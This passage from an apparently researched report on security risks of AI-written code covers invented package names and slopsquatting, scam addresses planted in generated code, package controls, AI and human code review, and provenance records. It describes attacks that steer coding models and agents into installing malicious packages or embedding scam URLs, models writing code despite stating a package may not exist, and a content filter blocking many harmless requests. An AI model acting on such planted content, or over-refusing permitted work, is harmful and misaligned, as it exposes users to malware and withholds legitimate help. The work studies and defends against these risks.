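They call an answer a hallucination if it relies on something that doesn't exist or can't be true, and they classify each one in three ways:

- **What it contradicts.** An absolute hallucination contradicts something that holds everywhere, such as a mathematical theorem. A relative one is false now but could become true, as when somebody publishes the missing package.
- **Where it would show up.** The code may fail to parse, or it may parse but call something that doesn't exist. It may also run normally while its comments or explanation make a false claim.
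- **How the model behaves.** It may invent something confidently, express doubt and write the code anyway, quietly solve a different problem, or fail to give a usable answer.

Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They answered the rest soundly, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Larger models did much better on theory but only slightly better on packages.

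| Model size | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

*Share of requests on which the models hallucinated. Crates are packages for the Rust programming language.*

Even the modest improvement in the last column comes from one model, MiniMax-M3, which invented details for half of the nonexistent npm packages and crates. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, did so for all 22. Without MiniMax-M3, the average for the large models would be about 94%, slightly worse than for the medium-sized ones. MiniMax-M3's caution also left 28 of the 361 requests unanswered, including eight solvable ones, because the model used up its whole output allowance on reasoning.

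The researchers put plausible false names in the requests, so these percentages don't measure how often models invent packages in everyday coding. A developer could pick up such a name from an AI-written tutorial or a colleague's faulty memory, but most requests don't contain one. All the models were open-weight, and each gave a single answer instead of working as an agent that could look the name up.

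In 19% of the hallucinations, the model wrote that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then produced the code anyway. The share was 29% for the three models that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. The exact shares are uncertain because the AI judge agreed with a human on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases checked, though it agreed on the basic outcome in 94%. Still, when a model writes that a package may not exist, the coding product could block the installation until someone has checked.

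The models wrongly refused one of 1,547 solvable requests, so over-refusal is not yet a problem here. They tended to notice requests that looked wrong, handling 86% of misspelled package names correctly, but they invented details for 94% of the correctly spelled fictional npm packages. Requests worded as routine documentation work produced more hallucinations (64%) than questions from someone learning the language (43%). That is a concern for coding agents, because tickets read like routine work. However, each request had only one wording, so other differences between the requests may explain part of the gap.

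### Invented names in everyday coding

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues produced the standard measurement for ordinary requests by testing 16 models released in 2023 and 2024 on about 40,000 programming questions. They found that 19.7% of the recommended packages overall did not exist, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

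In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models. They invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names they gave, and 2.2–3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was in the same range at 4.8%. The best commercial model of 2024 already had a rate of 3.6%, so the leading models have hardly improved since.

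The paper's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher. Python programs sometimes load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, `import cv2` loads `opencv-python`. Churilov had counted some of these correct names as inventions, but removed them for the November 2026 version and checked every remaining name twice against the live registries.

The new rates could still be too low for unfamiliar work, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. The rates could also be too high for current agents, which can search a package registry before they answer. None of the five models tested is among the strongest available today.

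The kind of request explains most of the difference between these figures and those in *Refusing the Impossible*. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested small models that run on a programmer's own computer. The rate of invented package names was 0–10% for routine coding requests and 40–73% for prompts designed to elicit them.

Invented names also repeat, which matters more to an attacker than the average rate. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 42% of the times a model gave an invented name. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach customers of several AI companies. The repetition also helps defenders, because a registry can reserve a short list of names. PyPI already prohibits some of them, and outsiders can't register four of the 16 npm names because they belong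 to an organisation's reserved group.

### Attacks and demonstrations

Attackers have published malware under names that a model might plausibly invent, but it is hard to show that a model led anyone to it. The strongest case is PhantomRaven, a campaign on npm that Koi Security uncovered in October 2025. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports 126 malicious packages and more than 86,000 downloads. The attackers chose names that a model might produce by shortening a real one, according to Hackaday's *PhantomRaven Attack Exploits NPM's Unchecked HTTP URL Dependency Feature* (2025). The packages looked harmless because they fetched their malicious code from an outside server during installation.

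Download counts don't record who installed a package or why. Security scanners and copies of the registry download almost every new package, and Eriksen estimates that they account for 60–100 downloads per package on the first day. For 126 packages, that would be 7,560–12,600 of the 86,000 downloads. Later versions may have attracted more automatic downloads, and people may have typed some of the shortened names themselves.

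The evidence of slopsquatting is weaker for an August 2026 campaign that published nearly 850 malicious npm packages, and nobody has shown that a model suggested any of their names. Paul McCarty of the research group OpenSourceMalware told The Hacker News (2026) that the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names assembled automatically from recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl", which fits random generation better.

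Churilov's study provides some evidence of how often people register invented package names. The list of names that all the models invented was accidentally public from 30 April 2026 until November. In about six months, people registered one of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. Publishing the list didn't cause an obvious rush to register them, but the study was too small to detect a rise to less than about 10%. One of the 25 registered packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others.

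If registered names come up in answers as often as other invented names, roughly one answer in 3,000 or 4,000 would contain a name that somebody had registered within those six months. Most registrations may be harmless, since researchers also reserve names to protect them. But the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

Two other well-known cases are demonstrations. In January 2026, Eriksen registered the package name `react-codeshift`, which a model had apparently blended from two real tools, and described the case in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The name had spread to 237 GitHub repositories through copied skill files. After an initial burst of downloads, the empty package still got one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions in those files. Nobody was harmed. *Top AI tools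 such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that in July researchers demonstrated "HalluSquatting", which applies the same idea mainly to invented repository names, and found nine popular AI platforms susceptible.

### Malicious addresses in generated code

Generated code can also connect to a criminal's server without installing a package. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a trading platform that had no official programming interface. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam website posing as the platform's interface. Within 30 minutes of running it, the user had lost about $2,500.

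Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, report that the scammers had spread fake documentation across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites where programmers look for help. To find out how common the problem was, the researchers built an automatic test with four steps:

1. Start with the text of a known scam page that is still online.
2. Have a language model write an ordinary programming request to which the page might seem relevant.
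3. Give the request to a second model and collect every web address in the code it writes.
4. Check the addresses with three services that detect malicious sites.

Across about 265,000 requests and four models from 2024 and early 2025, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then took 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce a malicious address and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of these requests again led to a malicious address. Neither figure shows how often this happens in everyday use, because every request came from a scam page and the second set included only requests on which all four earlier models had failed. About half of that set concerns cryptocurrency and related services.

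Although the requests are meant to be innocent, 342 of the 1,377 themselves mention a scam site's address or domain. Excluding them hardly changes the result, with rates from 13.8% to 48.8% on the other 1,035 requests.

The results for four of the seven models show what refusals contributed.

| Model | Malicious address, share of all requests | Requests blocked by a content filter | Malicious address, share of completed answers |
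|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of malicious programs mainly because its filter blocked 553 requests. The code it did write was not significantly safer than GPT-5's. If the blocked requests would have produced malicious programs at the same rate as the completed ones, the filter prevented about 123 malicious programs and about 430 harmless ones. A product that refuses more requests can therefore look safer on this test without being better at choosing safe addresses.

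General filters helped little. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the requests and detected at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Like the malicious bug reports, these programs contain no openly harmful language, and one that sends data to a scam site may look exactly like one that sends it to a bank. Letting GPT-4o search the web, with instructions to check every address, reduced its rate from 50.0% to 29.4%.

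Chen and colleagues recommend a more direct check, in which the product extracts each web address and looks it up in lists of known malicious sites before it shows the code. This would stop many of the scams in the test but not new ones. During the project, the researchers reported 62 active scam domains that were missing from a major blocklist.

### What each package control stops

The shop can put several controls between a generated name and an installed package. The table covers four common ones.

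| Control | Invented name, still unregistered | Invented name, registered by an attacker | Malicious update to a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Lockfile | No effect, but the install fails anyway | Misses it at the first install | Stops it until the team updates |
| Minimum age for releases | No effect, but the install fails anyway | Stops it only while the release is new | Stops it if someone discovers it in time |
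| Approved mirror | Stops it | Stops it unless someone approves it | Depends on how updates enter the mirror |

**Registry lookup** means checking that a package exists before installing it. This lets the agent correct an invented name before writing code that depends on it, but it is a weak security measure. The unregistered names it rejects are harmless, and an invented name passes the check once an attacker registers it.

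A suggested package can also exist and still be the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDFs. That package formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the PDF tool is `tabula-py`. A more useful lookup would also consider the package's age, publisher and purpose. Raj and Sahu's detector combines an existence check with a classifier that uses ten features of the name and its registry entry. *PackMonitor* restricts a model to package names on a list of real packages, but that list could include an attacker's package.

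**Lockfiles** record the exact version of every package that a project installed, usually with a digital fingerprint of the files. Later installations use the same code, even if an attacker has published a newer version. The fingerprint matters because a fixed version number alone does not guarantee a trustworthy download, as Abbas (2026) warns in *Packagist and Drupal Supply Chain Security Explained*. But a lockfile only preserves the original choice, so if the agent installs a slopsquatted package, every colleague who installs from that lockfile gets the same malware.

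**A minimum age** makes the package manager ignore releases that are less than, say, a week old. It works well when attackers take over a popular package, because so many people are watching that someone usually notices quickly. In August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of a real package with 671,000 downloads a month, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*. A registry lookup would have accepted them all because the name was correct. Even a one-day wait would have blocked the altered Cline release, which was available for about eight hours.

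Slopsquatted packages can outlast a minimum-age rule because they have no legitimate owner to raise the alarm. OpenSourceMalware reported a malicious npm package called Events Channel to Microsoft, which owns npm, and found it still available a week and a half later, with 168,000 downloads in total. The group's programme notes say a model invented the name, but the programme's hosts call the package a typosquat, meaning one whose name imitates a real package's. Either kind of package passes the age check if it stays available long enough. A minimum age also delays urgent security fixes unless the team makes exceptions. Coding agents already tend to suggest outdated versions, a problem that *YUL* (2026) addresses by checking the project's list of dependencies before the agent can install anything.

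**An approved mirror** is a private registry containing only packages that the organisation has accepted. It gives the best protection against invented names, because a package must be approved as well as exist. That protection disappears if the mirror automatically fetches missing packages from the public registry. A mirror that accepts every update to an approved package can also bring in a hijacked release. Sonatype advises victims to search their mirrors for leftover copies of the malware. Reviewing each new package may be too much work for a small organisation.

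The agent shouldn't be able to skip these checks. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested agents with malicious setup instructions and found that models that installed the wrong package without comment could detect the attack when asked to look for one. Adding a short security prompt and a fixed check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of this gap. Blocking install scripts would not have been enough to stop the August campaign, because its packages could also start their malware when a program loaded them.

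None of the four controls would have prevented the ChatGPT user's $2,500 loss, because the scam address was in the program itself. A sandbox that allowed connections only to approved servers would have stopped the script from sending the key.

### Writing the code instead of installing it

A team can also avoid some packages altogether. In July 2026, Singla and Davis proposed having an agent write a local replacement for just the part of a package that a project uses. They tested this with nine JavaScript packages, each in 20 projects. Claude Opus found where the project used the package, wrote a substitute, removed the package and ran the project's existing tests and other checks.

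In 166 of the 180 cases, every check that had passed before still passed. On average, the replacements offered 93% fewer functions and other features to the rest of the program. Singla and Davis emphasise that 99.8% of the individual checks passed. But a single failure can make a replacement unusable, so the 14 failed cases (7.8%) are a better guide to the risk.

Lodash, a large collection of general-purpose functions, accounted for four of the 14. Some replacements mishandled unusual cases, such as ordering test versions of a program or copying deeply nested data. Others produced objects that the rest of the program didn't recognise as the right type, or didn't fit the internal conventions of a web framework. Only nanoid, which generates random identifiers, and zod, which checks the format of data, had no failures.

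The study did not test security, and passing the same tests is weak evidence that a replacement is secure. Suppose a replacement for nanoid used a predictable source of random numbers. Its identifiers would look normal and the tests would probably pass, but an attacker might be able to guess the next identifier. The replacement that Singla and Davis print uses a secure source, but they do not report checking the others for this kind of flaw. A team that replaces a package this way no longer has to trust the package's publisher, but it has more AI-written code to review.

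The replacement also doesn't receive the original package's later security fixes. Dependency checkers look for packages by name, so they would no longer warn the team about a flaw the two share. Singla and Davis therefore recommend recording where each replacement came from and watching the original for changes. They consider the method most suitable for small, stable and well-tested uses, with a person reviewing the result. The shop could reasonably let its agent write a short function that formats dates, but a PDF library is large and complicated, so installing a well-known one under its correct name is probably safer.

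## Whether code review and scanning catch the flaws

A flaw in the online shop's invoice feature usually has to get past several checks before it can reach customers. The developer can read the agent's code, a scanner can inspect it, an AI reviewer can comment on the pull request, and a colleague can approve or reject it. Each check misses some flaws, so the share that gets through depends on how often all the checks miss the same ones.

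### The developer's own reading

An early experiment suggested that AI coding tools led people to write less secure code and feel more confident about it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks with security pitfalls. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant that ran on an early OpenAI model, and the other 14 worked without it.

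| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those who had it, people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure code did.

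The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The model is several generations out of date, and the comparison group had only 14 people, so each person counts for seven percentage points. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, the difference in security fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Experiments with newer tools have not clearly repeated the result. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers did one security task with GitHub Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, and another without it. None of their solutions was fully secure. The developers recognised this for eight solutions they wrote alone and three they wrote with Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 44 deliberately brought up security with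 Copilot, although all knew that the researchers would check for it.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, assigned 159 developers to work with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Security scores averaged 2.07 out of 5 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, and the differences were again not significant. Experienced programmers did better. But at least 93% of the working solutions in every group lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website submits a request in a logged-in user's name, so programmers evidently overlook such flaws with or without AI.

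None of these experiments used a current coding agent, and nobody appears to have repeated Perry and colleagues' comparison with one. Agents may weaken developers' own review of the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), some participants did a web development task with an agent that wrote the code, while others used a chatbot and wrote the code themselves. The agent improved productivity but harmed participants' understanding of their own code, which the researchers tested with questions and a follow-up task without the agent. A developer who can't explain how a function works is unlikely to notice that it lacks a condition.

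Developers may also rely on tests instead of reviewing the code closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that it was correct. The shop's tests pass even though the ownership check is missing. Agents seldom expose such gaps by asking what the user wants. In the real sessions that *SWE-chat* collected, agents like Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

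### What static analysis can see

Many static analysis tools look for known dangerous patterns and also trace data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm. If the agent pastes a customer's text directly into a database command, a scanner can trace that text to the command and report SQL injection. Scanning takes little time and normally produces the same results on the same code.

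The missing ownership check is much harder to detect this way. A query that returns any customer's invoice can be safe from SQL injection. It is a flaw only because customers should see only their own invoices, and that rule may not appear anywhere in the code. A team can write a custom check that rejects any invoice query without a customer ID, but only after someone has thought of the problem. Perry and colleagues mention a secure programming contest in which more flaws came from misunderstood security concepts than from the coding mistakes that static analysis tends to look for.

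Flaws that involve several files are hard for scanners to find because a scanner has to consider the different routes a value can take through the program. Each independent yes-or-no decision doubles the number of routes, so thirty decisions produce about a billion (2³⁰). Scanners therefore simplify or stop early, which leads to missed flaws and false alarms. They can also fail to follow a customer's text when one part of the program saves it in the database and another part reads it later. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) says that the scanner CodeQL misses flaws that appear only under particular conditions while the program is running.

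The share of flaws that static analysis misses varies too much by type of flaw to give a single rate. Semgrep found a problem in fewer than half of the finished MOSAIC-Bench chains, and CodeQL flagged none of the patches from Przymus and colleagues' malicious bug reports. Mousavi and colleagues tried a specialised scanner on their participants' code, but it did not detect the relevant connection mistakes effectively. They knew of no automated tool for the mistakes in the other task, which involved Google logins.

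Someone also has to check the scanners' warnings. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* ran several scanners on 2,315 pieces of AI-generated code and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities by hand. Checking the warnings was the study's main bottleneck, partly because many of the pieces were incomplete. A team with complete programs would have an easier job, but would have to repeat the checks for every release.

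### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read the pull request's description and the rest of the codebase, so it has a better chance of working out that invoices are private. The most informative test of current models is SecPRBench, from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026). It contains 265 real changes to nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. All but seven of the changes introduced a vulnerability, and those seven failed to remove one. The reviewer receives the change, its original description and the project's code, but no hint about the flaw. It gets credit only if it explains the cause correctly.

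Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%; these four scores are statistically indistinguishable. The other four models found between 32.5% and 59.2%. These results are impressive because every flaw had got past whatever review the projects carried out at the time. They don't show that AI reviewers are better than people, though, since the collection excludes flaws that people caught in review.

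The reviewers did worse on the kinds of flaw that scanners also have difficulty finding. On average, the eight models found 73.1% of memory errors but only 51.5% of logic errors. They found 69.6% of flaws that involved one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more. In about two thirds of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who acted on such a comment might change the code and leave the vulnerability in place.

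Claude Opus 5.5 both competed and judged the answers, but an older Claude model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts. Some models may also have been trained on the public fixes. A bigger limitation for the shop is that all nine projects are written in C, C++ or Rust, where memory errors are common. Missing permission checks are a more typical problem in web applications.

False alarms are harder to measure. The eight reviewers averaged between 1.6 and 3.6 comments per change. When Yang and colleagues repaired the flaw and asked again, the reviewers still reported something in 60–97% of cases. The researchers do not treat these comments as false alarms because some may describe other real problems, but a developer has to read them all to find out. Someone who read only the first comment from Opus 5.5 would have found about half of the flaws, compared with 74% for someone who read every comment.

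Running Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's security review software raised its detection rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, but also raised the average number of comments from 2.5 to 8.4 and the median cost from $0.35 to $3.65. With OpenAI's security plugin, GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer comments and found 47.5% of the flaws, down from 55.8%.

Other research confirms that AI reviewers tend to find fault with good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can strengthen this tendency. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the models reported several possible vulnerabilities in one harmless line that wrote a message to an error log.

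### When two checks miss the same flaw

Suppose a team uses two AI reviewers, and each misses 25% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches three quarters of what the first missed, and about 6% of flaws get past both (0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%). If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second catches nothing new, and 25% still get through. For cases in between, with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that gets past both is

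*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

The SecPRBench results give a rough estimate of ρ. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 117 of the 265 flaws and GPT-6 Sol missed 63. If their mistakes were independent, both would have missed about 28 of the same flaws, but they both missed 59, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. Comparing Opus 5.5 with and without Anthropic's security software gives almost the same correlation. At that level, about 17% of flaws would get past both reviewers in the example, nearly three times as many as simple multiplication predicts.

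Combining models from different companies catches many more flaws than using one model, but it does not solve the problem. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3, which come from three developers, each missed between 58 and 67 flaws, and all three missed 27 of the same ones. If their mistakes were independent, that overlap would have been only three or four. All eight models missed 23 of the same flaws, when independent mistakes would have left fewer than one.

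Two reviewers may miss the same flaws because they share training, or because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Imagine that half of all flaws are easy, with a 5% chance of being missed, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. Each reviewer then misses 25% overall. Even if neither reviewer's mistakes affect the other's, both miss about 10% of flaws, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

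Models from the same family seem to share more errors than unrelated models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and measured how often two of them agreed when both were wrong. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger of the paper's two main collections and 2.2 in the other. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so the best available reviewers may be less independent of one another than weaker ones.

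The same concern applies when the reviewer comes from the same family as the model that wrote the code. *Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 pieces of code with mathematically proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes when asked. The result would mean less if the models also flagged a large share of sound code.

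Song (2026) compared the two arrangements directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a more independent one. Only a third of the pieces were code, and none of the same-model records include the raw output that would confirm them. The shop can reasonably choose a reviewer from another company, but there is only weak evidence that this matters more than choosing a good reviewer.

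Different models can also fail together because they have the same incomplete instructions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 48 versions of a program that agents had written independently. It found 429 cases of versions failing together, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent, and traced many of the faults to a few weaknesses in the specification. The pattern held across different agents and programming languages. Combining the versions by majority vote still reduced failures considerably.

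If the shop's ticket doesn't say who may open an invoice, the model writing the code may let any logged-in customer open it, and the model reviewing the code may approve that, even if different companies made the two models. Adding the rule to both models' instructions could help more than adding a third model.

### Human reviewers and the volume of agent-written code

A colleague at the shop is more likely than any tool to know the rule already. But people have to read the code to apply what they know, and agents have given them more code to read.

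*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents with 4,027 by people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and all of the agents' pull requests come from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity).

| Author | Median size in changed lines | Share merged | Merged changes later undone, within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
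| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |

Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents, probably because they were much larger. There is no comparable figure for people's pull requests. Users choose which agent gets which task, so the table can't show which agent writes the best code.

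Kraishan used a simple text search to look for suspicious security patterns, such as passwords written into the program, and found them in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its pull requests also contained far more code. The results are reassuring evidence about careless slips of this kind, but a text search could not detect a missing ownership check.

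In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of the same 33,596 pull requests received no review and only 16% had a human reviewer. Much of this lack of review reflects which projects the agents worked in. In projects that also had pull requests by people, 30% of the agents' pull requests had a human reviewer, compared with 31% of people's.

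However, about 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests in those projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% of human comments on people's pull requests. The number of comments can therefore overstate how closely anyone examined the code.

More recent figures suggest that developers now merge agents' work unread less often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the level for people's pull requests, about 14%. But the developer who had started the agent was the only person who examined 40.1% of agent pull requests. The equivalent share for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

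That developer didn't write the code in the usual sense but isn't fully independent of it either. Agarwal and colleagues show that whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer. For security, not counting them seems safer, because someone who left a requirement out of the ticket may also fail to notice that it is missing from the code.

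Maintainers approve only some of the pull requests that agents send them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in five projects, where Devin opened almost all of the agents' pull requests. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. About 95% of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. Of those without approval, 61% of people's were merged, usually by the author, compared with 12% of the agents'.

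An AI review doesn't necessarily replace a person's decision. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45.2% of pull requests with only AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with only human reviewers. The AI reviewers commented without approving or rejecting anything, so the merge rate may be lower just because nobody took an interest in the changes.

Surveys by security companies are weaker evidence than these records. *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a third of security chiefs still rely on manual code review before launch. The survey appears to come from Salt Security, which sells security products and benefits from worry about AI safety.

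None of these studies measured how many flaws human reviewers catch in agents' code. Merge rates and waiting times don't measure this either, because a maintainer may reject a secure change as unwanted or approve an insecure one after a careful reading. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. SecPRBench makes that claim plausible for many flaws that a reviewer can recognise from the code, but much less plausible for flaws that depend on a rule only the team knows.

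### Audits of old code and machine-checked proofs

AI reviewers can also examine code merged years ago, and the case for optimism is strongest there. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) is sceptical of AI as a remedy for insecure AI-written code, but acknowledges that AI tools increasingly find unknown vulnerabilities in software that experts have already examined or tested heavily with automatically generated inputs. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

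Such audits should become more useful with each generation of models. On SecPRBench, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A team can run each new model on its old code, so a flaw that gets past review today may soon be found. If defenders do this regularly, AI could leave widely used software more secure than it was before coding agents existed, even if the agents keep adding new flaws.

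Livshits mainly objects that attackers can run the same searches. A defender has to find and repair every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one and may have a better model or more computing power. An audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because the tool may never have reached the flawed part of the program. Next year's models may also find flaws that this year's miss.

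Formal verification avoids this weakness. Someone states precisely what a program must or must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the statement holds in every case it covers. This used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

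Each proof covers only the properties and conditions it specifies. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided that they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. A proof about memory errors also wouldn't reveal that a program gives private data to the wrong person.

The shop could, in principle, have an agent prove that its website never shows a customer somebody else's invoice, but a person would have to state or at least confirm that rule. Livshits expects this to be the weak point, because people who vibe code tend to accept whatever the AI proposes. Automatic checking also leaves some cases undecided. Livshits cites Astrogator, which compares programs with a formal description of what the user wants. It verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones, and a person may have to review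 the rest.

Writing down the rule may take most of the effort in catching the missing ownership check, because an ordinary test of the rule would then expose the flaw. A proof could cover every customer and every way of requesting an invoice, including ones nobody thought to test.

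## Provenance records and legal duties for shipped code

After review, the online shop releases its code, and the people who depend on that release usually can't see how the team made it. Provenance records can supply some of this history. They can list the packages in a program, link the finished files to a particular version of the source code, or mark changes that an AI tool wrote. Good records help people find affected software after someone discovers a flaw, and they may matter in a dispute over who pays for the damage, but they don't make the code safe.

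### One release and its records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program, including the components inside those components. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in thirteen other countries updated their advice on what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials* recommends recording each component's name, version, producer and licence, an identifier for looking it up in databases, and a hash (a digital fingerprint of the file). Every new version of a program should have its own SBOM.

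Build provenance covers the step from source code to finished files. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for protecting that step, and its *Build* page sets out four levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
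| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

Suppose version 3.8 of the shop's software adds the invoice download. The agent wrote the function and installed a PDF package, and a hosted platform built the release at level 2.

| Record | What it shows about version 3.8 | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | It contains a particular version of the PDF package and that package's dependencies | The package could be malicious, or the list could be incomplete |
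| Signed build provenance | The platform built these exact files from a particular commit | The commit could contain a flaw |
| AI label on the commit | Someone, or the tool itself, declared that an agent helped | Unlabelled commits could also be the agent's work |

Any customer could still open a stranger's invoice even if all three records were accurate. Level 3 would only give stronger assurance that the flawed function in the release is the same one the team approved. According to SLSA, its levels don't show whether developers followed secure coding practices. They also don't address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. An attacker who registers an invented package name could publish malicious source code openly, build it on a respectable platform and get valid provenance for it.

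Provenance works better against someone who tampers with a genuine product. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where Codecov's customers downloaded its software. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. The altered Cline release, published with a stolen token, was similar. But the record has to be checked, ideally by the registry when it accepts a package or by the package manager before it installs one.

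CISA's minimum requirements for SBOMs do not include a check for missing components, a gap noted in TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. CISA does suggest analysing the finished program for unlisted components. Coding agents may make omissions more common. If an agent copies part of a package into the shop's own code, there may be no separate component to list, and a later search for the package's name would miss the copy.

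### Whether anyone can record AI authorship reliably

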